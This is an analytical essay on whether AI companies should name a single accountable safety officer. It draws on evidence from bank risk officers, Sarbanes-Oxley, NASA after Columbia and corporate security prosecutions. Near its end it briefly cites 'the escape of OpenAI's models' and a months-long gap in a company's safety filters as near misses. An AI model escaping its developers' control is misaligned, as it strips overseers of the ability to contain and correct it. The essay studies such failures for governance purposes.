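|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's shortfalls in testing, 2024 | Unclear | The company, in a published review | No sign that it did |
| Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4, May 2025 | Chief executive and officer | Kaplan, in explaining the decision | The policy probably did; the officer's own effect is unknown |
| Anthropic's delay of Mythos, spring 2026 | Chief executive and officer | Amodei, in claiming credit | Unknown |
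| Anthropic's AI research threshold, November 2026 | Unclear | The company, in a filing; McCandlish, in responding to METR | No known effect on a release |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Chief executive and officer | Amodei | Unknown; Amodei would probably have acted anyway |
| OpenAI's two requested delays, before May 2026 | Board committee | Board committee, according to Kolter | Probably |
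| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | Company leadership | The company | Unknown |
| Microsoft's test in India, 2022 | Joint safety board | Microsoft | No; Microsoft started without the board |

### Delays that leave no public trace

An effective safety officer may delay or change releases without leaving much public evidence. Teams that expect a refusal will fix a model before they ask for approval, or never ask. If the officer refuses, the company has reasons to keep quiet, including trade secrets, legal risk and embarrassment for the team that built the model. Companies also seldom publish planned launch dates, so the public usually sees only the actual date.

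If companies rarely disclose vetoes, the absence of public ones is only weak evidence that an officer lacks power. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a powerful officer blocks two releases in a year and the company independently has a one in ten chance of disclosing each veto. The probability that no veto becomes public is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, compared with 100 percent for a powerless officer. Someone who at first thought the two kinds of officer equally likely should, after a year without a public veto, lower the probability of a powerful one only from 50 percent to about 45 percent.

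Announced delays are biased in the other direction, because a company is more likely to publicise a delay that makes it look careful. Anthropic had reason to want to look careful in November. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people had protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the training delay. Investors may have been reacting to other news, but the announcement evidently did not frighten them.

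The delay may still have been sincere. Losing six weeks matters when, as Amodei wrote, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a list of announced delays is a poor measure of how often safety concerns prevail inside a company. The exchange between Amodei and Calvin is a poor measure too, because each chose examples that supported his view. Calvin's examples included Anthropic's heavy spending on accelerating AI research and its abandonment of the promise to pause. Amodei considered the spending ordinary business and defended the policy change as necessary flexibility.

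Companies had less control over how some of the most useful evidence came out. A former employee told a reporter about the test in India. METR kept control of its conclusions about Anthropic, although Anthropic decided which evidence METR could publish. Kolter disclosed the two requests by OpenAI's committee only under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit, and they might otherwise still be secret.

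## What happened when other industries named a responsible person?

Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer for only three years, and most of the officer's work is confidential. Banks, food companies and NASA have held named people responsible for dangerous decisions for much longer. The best evidence comes from banking, because banks publish accounts, their shares trade every day, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested many of them at once. Appointing a risk officer seems to have done little by itself. Banks did better when the officer had high rank and direct access to the board, though it is hard to show that the officer was the reason.

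### Banks with stronger risk officers

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, followed 72 listed US bank groups, which held 78 percent of the country's banking assets in 2007. Only 40 percent had a chief risk officer or equivalent in 1994. By 2008 all did, so merely having one cannot explain why some banks came through the financial crisis much better than others.

Ellul and Yerramilli therefore measured how much influence the officer seemed to have in each bank. Their index combines whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, how their pay compared with the chief executive's, whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance, and whether that committee met more often than average. Pay is a rough guide to power, and companies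 disclose it only for their five best-paid executives, so the researchers had to estimate it for lower-ranking officers.

The main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year, which was 4.7 percent across the sample. When a bank's index was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the next year was 5.4 percent lower in a comparison across banks and 13.2 percent lower in a comparison of each bank with itself over time. The typical loss on a very bad day would therefore fall from 4.7 percent to between 4.1 and 4.4 percent, a useful but modest improvement.

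Banks with higher scores before the crisis also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during it. At first they appeared to hold fewer of the mortgage-backed securities that set off the crisis, but that result disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for the biggest banks' especially large holdings.

### Careful banks may choose stronger officers

A cautious bank may take few risks and also appoint a strong risk officer, because its leaders worry about losses. The officer would then look effective even if nobody followed the officer's advice. The bias can also run the other way. A bank that plans to trade heavily in complicated products may hire a strong officer to keep track of them, which would make strong officers look dangerous.

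Ellul and Yerramilli examined how banks responded to Russia's financial crisis of 1998. The banks with the worst losses did not strengthen their controls the most, as would be expected if banks adjusted their controls to their risks. Their controls stayed weaker than other banks' over the following decade. This suggests that some banks had a lasting appetite for risk that affected both their losses and the standing of their risk staff.

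Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a lasting culture, but not of a change in the bank's attitude to risk. For example, a new chief executive might cut risk and promote the risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such changes could not entirely explain their results, but they acknowledged that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

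### Reporting to the board or the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied whether the risk officer's boss made a difference to a bank's performance. They used 2006 data on 372 US banks and compared the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. The average bank's shares lost 38 percent. Having the chief risk officer on the executive board made no clear difference to returns.

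Banks' returns did seem to depend on whom the risk officer reported to. Among 85 mostly larger banks with enough information, those whose risk officer reported directly to the board had returns 24 to 33 percentage points higher than otherwise similar banks. Where the officer reported to the chief executive, returns were 28 to 37 points lower. Aebi and colleagues suggest that a chief executive focused on growth may neglect the risk officer's warnings.

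These differences are very large, but they rest on very few banks. Seven officers reported to the board and six to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could have changed the estimates a great deal. Aebi and colleagues also wrote that they had no valid statistical tool for ruling out hidden differences between the banks.

A bank with a board risk committee did worse, other things being equal, but each additional committee meeting in 2006 was associated with a better return. In the fullest comparison of the 85 banks, a committee had to meet an estimated six or seven times a year to make up for the disadvantage, while the average committee met about four times. Infrequent meetings may be a sign that a bank set up its committee for show.

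Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had a reporting line much like the one Aebi and colleagues favoured. According to Fortune (2023), its chief risk officer reported to a board-level risk committee, which also hired and evaluated the officer and could dismiss them. But the bank had no permanent risk officer for part of 2022, as interest rates rose and its venture capital customers struggled. It appointed a successor in January 2023. The bank did not tell Fortune who had managed its risks in the interim.

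### When the law required a risk officer

After the crisis, rules under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. Cautious banks may be more likely to choose strong risk officers, which makes it hard to tell whether the officers themselves reduce risk. The rules help with this problem because some banks made the change only when the law required it.

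Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, compared those banks with others that already complied when the law passed. Their main measure of risk was the volatility of daily share returns. They calculated:

effect = (change in risk at banks that had to comply) − (change in risk at banks that already complied)

Volatility, the measure of risk, fell in both groups after the law, but it fell no further at banks that had to add a committee than at banks that did not. At banks that had to add a risk officer, it ended up higher relative to banks that did not, by about 23 percent of the median bank's volatility.

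That last result is weak, because only four banks had to add an officer. Volatility also rose more during the crisis at banks that already had one, so their volatility had further to fall afterwards, and the apparent harm vanished when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) is the researchers' summary of a later version, which extends the data to 2018 and covers 120 variations of the analysis. Risk was significantly lower in 3 percent of them and significantly higher in 14 percent, with no clear effect in the other 83 percent. The variations overlap heavily, so they provide much less evidence than 120 separate studies would.

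The researchers could check whether a bank had a risk officer, but they could not tell from public filings whether that person had the right experience or actually reported to the chief executive and the risk committee, as the rules required. Some banks may have appointed a risk officer without giving that person any power. Banks' annual filings did mention "risk" more often, an average of 322 times in 2015, up from 170 in 2005.

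David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the mortgage company Freddie Mac, tried to warn senior managers about risky home loans before the financial crisis but did not have enough power to restrain them (Ellul 2015, *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance*).

### Could a risk officer make things worse?

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) argues that risk officers encouraged banks to buy the complex derivatives that later hurt them. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or a currency. The University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, reports that the study covered the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010. Banks with a chief risk officer used more of the riskiest derivatives, but no more of the safer, traditional ones.

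The researchers offer two explanations. Risk managers had lost influence during the boom of the 1990s and won it back by promising to raise profits for a given level of risk, which made them keener on derivatives. Also, once a senior person was in charge of risk, other managers may have felt less need to watch their own behaviour. This second explanation resembles the diffusion of responsibility in the bystander experiments, except that the managers would be relying on one particular person rather than a group.

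A simpler explanation is that banks planning to expand in derivatives hired risk officers to help. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations had stronger risk functions. Pernell pointed out that many Canadian banks appointed chief risk officers without getting into nearly as much trouble, so the title alone cannot be the cause.

The banking studies conflict less than they seem to, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured an officer's standing, while the Dodd-Frank research measured whether there was an officer at all. Together, the studies give little reason to expect much from a law like New York's short-lived requirement to designate senior personnel, unless the law also gives those people some authority.

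### Britain's named senior managers

After the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Britain's main response was the Senior Managers Regime, which was meant to assign responsibility to individuals more precisely. It began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most financial firms.

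Anyone in a senior management post, including a bank's chief risk officer, needs a regulator's approval. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map showing how the statements fit together. Regulators also list responsibilities that a firm must assign to someone. They can penalise a manager if the firm breaks a rule in his or her area, but they must show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. An earlier plan would have made managers prove their own innocence, but Parliament dropped it before it took effect.

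The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, surveyed firms for a 2020 evaluation, and about 95 percent of them said the regime had improved individual behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator and there was no comparison group.

Regulators have punished only a handful of senior managers under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that the bank was treating as whistleblowing, but he kept his job. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, about £82,000 over a 2018 computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. TSB itself had already paid £48.65 million in fines. The regime worked as designed in Abarca's case, because regulators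 could identify the executive responsible for the outside supplier and ask what he had done to check that the supplier was ready.

A small number of fines could mean that managers have become careful, or that regulators find cases hard to prove. It is impossible to tell which from sanctions alone. For much the same reason, a lack of public vetoes is weak evidence about a safety officer.

The government and regulators are now making the regime lighter. *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HFW, reports that they want to halve its overall burden while keeping individual accountability. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) describes a widespread wish to streamline the rules without losing their benefits. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct, lists changes to criminal record checks, statements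 of responsibilities and responsibility maps, among others, in its *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026). Most of these changes took effect on April 24, 2026. Larger reforms need legislation, and HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) includes a proposal to give regulators less time to decide on applications.

The reforms also affect the "12-week rule", which lets someone cover temporarily for an absent senior manager without approval. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026) notes that firms wanted more flexibility. Giving a firm time to find a good replacement is reasonable, but Silicon Valley Bank is a reminder of why a regulator might want some limit. No comparable rule limits how long an AI company may leave a safety post empty.

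### Personal liability in the United States

American food and drug law can hold an executive criminally liable without proof of intent or even knowledge of a violation. The leading case is *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse and later in its Baltimore warehouse. They wrote to Park about the Baltimore warehouse, which was cleaner at the next inspection but still had rodents.

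Park said he had delegated the problem to people he trusted. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction. It ruled that prosecutors had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and the authority to prevent or correct the violation, and that he had failed to do so. His fine was $50 on each of five counts.

Under this rule, which lawyers call the responsible corporate officer doctrine, liability depends on actual power as well as job title. An executive can argue in defence that he or she was powerless to prevent the violation. If a similar rule applied to AI, a safety officer whose advice the chief executive could freely ignore would have a better defence than the chief executive.

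Penalties can be much heavier than Park's. In 2015 a judge sentenced Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg company, to three months in prison each over a salmonella outbreak. They had pleaded guilty but said they had not known the eggs were contaminated. Such cases are rare, and there is little good evidence on whether the doctrine makes other executives more careful.

The evidence is better for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to personally certify its financial reports. They must state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20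 years in prison.

Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys examined thousands of US companies in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008). They estimated how far companies had adjusted accounting judgments, such as how many customers would fail to pay, to improve their reported profits. These adjustments increased until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed, then fell. But companies made more use of other methods, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These methods change the business itself, so the accounts can be accurate even when the decisions are bad.

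The study cannot isolate the effect of certification, because the act also changed auditing and internal controls, and the scandals had frightened executives. Still, the shift suggests a risk in asking an AI executive to certify a safety report. The report might become more accurate while the company moved its most doubtful decisions outside what the report covers.

A signature does not guarantee a conviction either. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive tried under the act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, even though all five of the company's former chief financial officers had pleaded guilty to their parts in the fraud.

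### NASA after the loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on February 1, 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but mission managers did not obtain them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organisation had contributed to the accident as much as the foam strike had. The shuttle programme paid for much of the safety work on its own flights and could decide how much oversight it needed. A safety chief in Houston also held a safety post within the programme. Safety staff attended important meetings but contributed little. The board recommended that an authority with its own funding from headquarters, and no responsibility for cost or schedule, control the shuttle's technical requirements and any exceptions to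 them. It also wanted headquarters to have direct authority over the programme's safety staff.

NASA created an independent technical authority under its chief engineer, then reorganised it in 2006 to run through the engineering departments of its centres, with parallel authorities for safety and health. Before a shuttle launch that July, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded that they opposed flying because more foam might come loose. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them.

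Neither man tried to take the matter further. They accepted that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, so their objection was mainly about losing the vehicle. The flight went well. The independent officers had not stopped the launch, but Griffin had to make the decision openly, knowing that if the flight went wrong, everyone would see whose advice he had rejected.

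The shuttle flew 22 missions after Columbia without another fatal accident. This is weak evidence for the reforms, because NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would be (1 − 2/113)²², or about two in three. NASA had also redesigned parts of the fuel tank and begun inspecting the heat shield in orbit, either of which could have made flights safer without any change in who answered to whom.

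### How far the comparison reaches

In banking, the best results were associated with a risk officer who had high rank, high pay, and a direct line to the board, and with a risk committee that met often. *Risk governance*, a study of US bank groups, also links better performance to boards that adopted risk appetite practices, which set out how much risk the bank is willing to take. The board at NASA would have added separate funding, and the EU code separates monitoring from research for similar reasons.

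Anthropic's responsible scaling officer would count as senior, since both people known to have held the post are co-founders, but the company has not published who can dismiss the officer. OpenAI's head of safety reports into the research organisation, an arrangement closer to the shuttle programme's old one.

AI developers also have no settled measure of the risks that matter most. A bank can calculate its worst trading days from a year of share prices, while Anthropic and METR could not agree on how much AI was speeding up research. Ellul describes a similar difficulty with mortgage-backed securities, which were too new for the usual statistics. Judgments about them were subjective, and executives could cite the models' limits to discount a risk manager's opinion. He argues that a strong, independent risk function is most valuable in these circumstances. If so, AI companies may need such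 a function more than banks do, though outsiders would find it harder to tell whether it was working.

Routine inspection is another difference. Park's case began when government inspectors found rodents, and bank examiners can ask to see a risk officer's work at any time. No American agency regularly examines AI developers in this way. The EU's AI Office can evaluate models but has few staff to do it. Regular inspection strengthens an officer's case for fixing a problem, because the officer can warn that an inspector will find it, not just that somebody might.

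The banking researchers could also study many companies, many years and a crisis. Only about a dozen AI developers have published safety frameworks, and none has yet caused the kind of catastrophe the frameworks are meant to prevent. Share prices would also be a poor measure, because most of the harm from such a catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares in the company. Researchers comparing safety officers will probably have to rely on near misses, such as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters or the escape of OpenAI's models, and companies still decide how many of those to disclose.

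## Should one person decide, and how independent should they be?

Several people should probably check a model separately, and one named person should be accountable for the decision. A single decision-maker cannot assume that somebody else has looked for a problem. But one person can miss problems that a second or third may notice.

Suppose three reviewers examine a model, their mistakes are independent, and any one of them can stop the release. If each catches 70 percent of serious flaws, together they miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent. If each relaxes because the others are also checking, and catches only 40 percent, together they miss 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 percent. A single reviewer who knows nobody else will check, and so catches 80 percent, misses 20 percent, slightly fewer than the three relaxed reviewers.

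These numbers are invented, and the drop to 40 percent is steep. The three reviewers do worse than the single one only if each catches fewer than about 41.5 percent of flaws. A drop of 25 percent, as in Cymek's monitoring experiment, would take each reviewer from 70 to 52.5 percent. The three would then miss about 11 percent of flaws, roughly half as many as the single reviewer. But Cymek's teams did no better than one person, so a real group may do worse than this calculation suggests.

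The example also assumes that one objection is enough to stop a release. If two of the three reviewers have to object, the group misses 21.6 percent of flaws, even though each reviewer still catches 70 percent. But letting any one reviewer stop a release holds up more safe models. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10 percent of safe models, independently of the others, the three together hold up about 27 percent of them.

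### When everyone reads the same report

The assumption of independence matters most. Suppose one flaw in five doesn't show up in the test results that all three reviewers read. Each reviewer can still catch 70 percent of all flaws by catching 87.5 percent of the visible ones. But together they now miss 20.2 percent of flaws, instead of the 2.7 percent they would miss if their errors were independent, and adding more reviewers who read the same results can't bring that below 20 percent.

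Engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Every safety system there had at least one duplicate. But two days before the accident, workers left a valve closed after a routine test, and nothing in the control room showed its position. When the backup cooling system started, its water could not get through. The operators then misread the instruments and switched off the remaining pumps.

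At Anthropic, everyone from the drafters' colleagues to the trustees reviews much the same Risk Report. If the experts who drafted it never ran an important test, later readers may not realise it is missing. A gap in the company's filters lasted eleven months despite several such layers of review. So someone who runs their own tests, or questions the staff who ran the company's tests, adds more than another reader would.

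Reviewers can also make the same mistake for social reasons. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on managing intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers warn that reviewers may miss errors because they think too much alike or because someone more senior has intimidated them. Having each reviewer write down a conclusion before seeing anyone else's would help with both problems and take little effort.

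### Which kinds of accountability improve judgment?

The case for a single decision-maker assumes that people judge better when they know they will have to explain themselves. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed a large body of research on when accountability reduces bias, makes no difference or makes bias worse. A later review, Hall (2015), cites their work as showing that accountability can both reduce and increase bias.

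The psychologist Philip Tetlock said in an interview with Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability helps only when people expect questions from an audience that they respect and whose views they do not know, and when they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

People who know what their audience thinks tend to move towards that view without thinking any harder. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's earlier work, people who don't know the audience's views think in more complex ways and try to anticipate objections. A safety officer who answers only to the chief executive usually knows what the chief executive wants. Outside directors may be harder to predict, which is a modest argument for having the officer answer to them.

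Holding people accountable after a decision is more likely to make them defensive. People who must explain a decision that turned out badly tend to look for ways to justify it, and may commit further to the failing course. Psych Safety reports that two researchers found this tendency strongest among decision-makers with little job security and a sceptical board.

Anthropic's procedure mixes helpful and harmful kinds of accountability. The officer knows from the start that directors, trustees and sometimes outside reviewers will read the Risk Report, which should encourage care. But directors usually see it only after the approval, when the officer already has a decision to defend. A short meeting before the decision, where the officer gives directors the evidence on both sides, would fit the research better.

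### Judging the result or the reasoning

A company can hold an officer accountable for how a decision turns out or for how carefully the officer made it. Many researchers have preferred the second because people anxious about results can become rigid. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested both in a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants. Participants forecast, among other things, whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory and whether North Korea would test a long-range missile.

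The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to be held accountable for their accuracy, for how well they followed guidelines on good reasoning, for both, or for neither. Accountable forecasters did better than those held accountable for neither. Those judged on accuracy made more accurate forecasts than those judged on reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those judged on reasoning shared their knowledge more effectively, which helped the people who read their explanations.

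*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) pooled nine experiments, including this tournament, and found no clear overall difference between judging people on their results and judging them on their reasoning. Judging results worked better for complex tasks but worse for simple ones. This pattern is tentative because only three of the experiments used simple tasks, and findings varied widely even among tasks of similar difficulty.

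A company cannot score a safety officer's decisions by whether catastrophes happen, because there may never be one, and an officer who holds back a dangerous model prevents the event that would have proved the decision right. The company could instead score the officer's predictions about smaller events, such as whether outside testers will get past a model's filters within a month. Someone other than the officer should choose the questions, since the officer could raise the score by picking easy ones. Tetlock and Mellers expect that managers of analysts could raise their accuracy scores by adding easy predictions. They compare this to managers at the food company Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose and changed the timing of shipments to make sure they did.

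Accountability can also change which mistakes people make without reducing the total. Tetlock and Mellers imagine three equally skilled analysts judging whether countries are building nuclear weapons. The analyst who most fears missing a real programme will raise the most false alarms, but will be no better than the others at telling which countries have one. An officer who expects severe punishment for approving a dangerous model may likewise refuse more safe ones. Better tests would help the officer tell safe models from dangerous ones, which harsher penalties might not do.

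Most of this evidence comes from experiments on individuals, many of them students, and none of it from AI companies. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, which covers 266 experiments, reports many benefits of accountability but cautions that the results do not always carry over to public administration. They may also not apply to a safety officer negotiating with a chief executive, a situation very different from a laboratory experiment.

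### Would a named officer become a scapegoat?

Naming one person may give a company someone to blame when a decision goes wrong. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and of the people who designed and managed it.

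Newspapers mostly blamed the Three Mile Island accident on human error. The operators had made serious mistakes, but they had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water in one of the main tanks. The clogged pipe that started the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it. The operators had little control over either problem.

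Elish was writing about people who operate machines, so the idea applies only loosely to executives. A co-founder with a large share of the votes, like the two people known to have served as Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, is an unlikely scapegoat. The risk is greater for a head of safety who reports to a research executive and can only advise. The closest precedents are two American cases against corporate security chiefs.

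Joseph Sullivan became chief security officer of the ride-hailing company Uber in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating an earlier data breach there. He testified to the FTC under oath in November 2016. Ten days later, he learned that hackers had broken in again through the same weakness and taken records on about 57 million users and drivers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*.

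According to the appeals court's opinion, in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Uber then paid the hackers $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement that presented the theft as legitimate security research. Sullivan helped draft the agreement and told Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, that the hackers had signed. He did not tell the general counsel or the FTC. When a new chief executive asked about the breach, Sullivan falsely said that the hackers had not downloaded any data. The new chief executive found out the truth, fired him and disclosed the breach.

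A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the investigation and concealing a felony. Prosecutors wanted 15 months in prison, but the judge, William Orrick, gave him three years of probation and a $50,000 fine. Orrick asked why Kalanick had faced no charges, calling him "at least as culpable", according to The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict*. The appeals court upheld the conviction, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to its *Order List* (2026) of June 29.

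The jury convicted Sullivan of hiding the breach from investigators, not of failing to prevent it or making a hard decision badly. Orrick thought many of the security officers who wrote to the court had not understood this distinction. Dozens of security officers thought Kalanick and a company lawyer had made Sullivan a scapegoat, and they were partly right, because his boss was not charged.

The other case concerned SolarWinds, a software company. In 2020 hackers, widely thought to be Russian intelligence, put malicious code into an update that thousands of its customers could install. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025) describes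 it as the SEC's first cybersecurity case against someone in that job.

In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the claims, leaving only those about how the company's website had described its passwords and access controls. The SEC later accepted that SolarWinds had followed several of the practices it described. The two sides announced a settlement in principle but never completed it, and on November 20, 2025, the SEC dropped the case permanently. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says the decision does not necessarily reflect the SEC's position on other cases.

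Brown received no penalty, but he was a defendant for more than two years. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders had feared the case would discourage security officers from writing down weaknesses. A similar fear could do real damage at an AI company, because an officer who expects to see candid notes in a lawsuit may stop writing them. METR, for example, could criticise Anthropic's public account of its research speed partly because the private report recorded the company's doubts.

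One reply to the scapegoat objection is that blame should match authority. An officer who could have stopped a release but approved it can fairly answer for that choice. An officer who could only advise should answer for the quality of the advice, and the chief executive should answer for rejecting it. American food and drug law already takes this approach.

The reply is sound in principle, but Sullivan's case shows that prosecutors may not charge everyone who had authority. A dated record of what the officer recommended and who overruled it, like the one NASA's two objectors left in 2006, would give an honest officer some protection. It would also expose an officer who saw a danger and stayed silent.

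### An insider or an outsider?

A research leader has advantages as a safety officer. Someone who has trained large models is more likely to notice that a test was too easy, or that a promised fix will not work. Researchers may also take a refusal more seriously from a colleague whose work they admire. An outsider might have to rely on the explanations of the team under review.

The drawback of having a research leader decide is that they may be judging their own work. A poor result can mean they chose the wrong training method or set an unrealistic schedule. They may sincerely believe the model is safe and still apply a lower standard to evidence in its favour. Colleagues who report to them might hesitate to disagree.

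Sullivan had both knowledge and standing. He was a former prosecutor, was also Uber's deputy general counsel, and helped present the company's security programme to the FTC. At his sentencing he said that, unlike many security executives, he had a voice at the company, and he told the judge, "I should have fought for transparency." But he also had more reason than an outsider to hide the second breach, because it contradicted what Uber had told investigators about a programme he ran.

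Shares in the company can make the conflict worse. An officer with $500 million in shares would lose $10 million on paper if a delay cut the price by 2 percent. The price may not fall, though, and Anthropic's rose on the day it announced its training delay. Owning shares also gives an officer a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company. But the officer can lose no more than the shares are worth, while the harm to everyone else could be far greater.

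The size of a safety officer's shareholding may be a poor guide to the pressure it creates. A wealthy founder can probably ignore a $10 million loss more easily than a mid-level employee can risk unvested shares they need to buy a house. A company could reduce this conflict of interest by paying its safety officer in cash or having the officer sell shares on a fixed schedule. It should probably keep the pay high, as banks with stronger risk officers did.

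Too much independence has drawbacks as well. Tetlock and Mellers compare intelligence agencies with the US Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates largely free of political control. There is evidence that more independent central banks manage the economy better. But Tetlock and Mellers worry that analysts who answered only to one another might end up writing only for their peers, as some academics do. A safety office that nobody else could question might block models over remote dangers while missing more ordinary ones.

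Who the officer reports to also matters. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of accountable managers, found that they sometimes emphasise what is acceptable to the people they answer to over what is most accurate. An officer who reports to a research executive may therefore learn to make arguments that researchers like. An experienced researcher who has left research management and reports to the board would avoid much of this problem and still have the technical knowledge. That knowledge would go out of date, perhaps within a year or two at the current pace, so the officer would need skilled staff who still work with the newest models.

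### What different designs would cost

Companies can give an officer more independence in several ways. The table compares four of them.

| Design | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A separate officer with a veto | The chief executive cannot launch over the officer's objection | The officer may know less about the models, and will sometimes block safe ones |
| Joint approval with the chief executive | Either person can stop a release | Each may rely on the other's checks, and the officer may give way to a boss |
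| Direct access to the board | Directors can hear a warning before management has softened it | Part-time directors may act slowly, and need expert help to judge the warning |
| Protected tenure | The officer can refuse without risking the job | The company may have to keep a poor officer |

An officer with a veto needs protected tenure. Tenure might also improve the officer's judgment, if insecure people are the most likely to defend a bad decision. A fixed term of perhaps three years, with dismissal only by the board and for stated reasons, would limit the damage from a poor appointment. The officer might still become more agreeable as reappointment approached, so a single longer term could be better.

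Joint approval is the easiest of the four to adopt, and Anthropic already uses it. But two signatures can look like two checks when one person has merely trusted the other. To make this less likely, each signatory could record which evidence they examined and what would have changed their mind. That would take a few hours per decision, which is little time compared with the months spent training the model.

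A temporary veto may be the best compromise. The officer could hold up a release for, say, 14 days while the board heard from both the officer and the research team. The board could then overrule the officer, but only in writing. Even if a quarter of these holds proved unnecessary, each would delay a release by two weeks. That is a real loss when rivals are only a few months behind, but much smaller than the loss an unlimited veto could cause.

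Different people can hold the power to stop work and the power to approve it. Many employees could have the right to pause a training run or a release for a few hours, as OpenAI's on-call staff do when an alarm sounds, because each additional person might notice a problem that others missed. Only the named officer and the chief executive could restart it. Staff would sometimes stop work for no good reason, but everyone would know who had decided that it was safe to continue.

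Small developers have fewer choices. A company with 40 employees may have nobody who understands its models well but did not help build them. It could pay an outside specialist to review each major release and let that person speak to the board without management present. A specialist with many clients would be less afraid of losing one, but also less likely to hear what staff tell each other informally.
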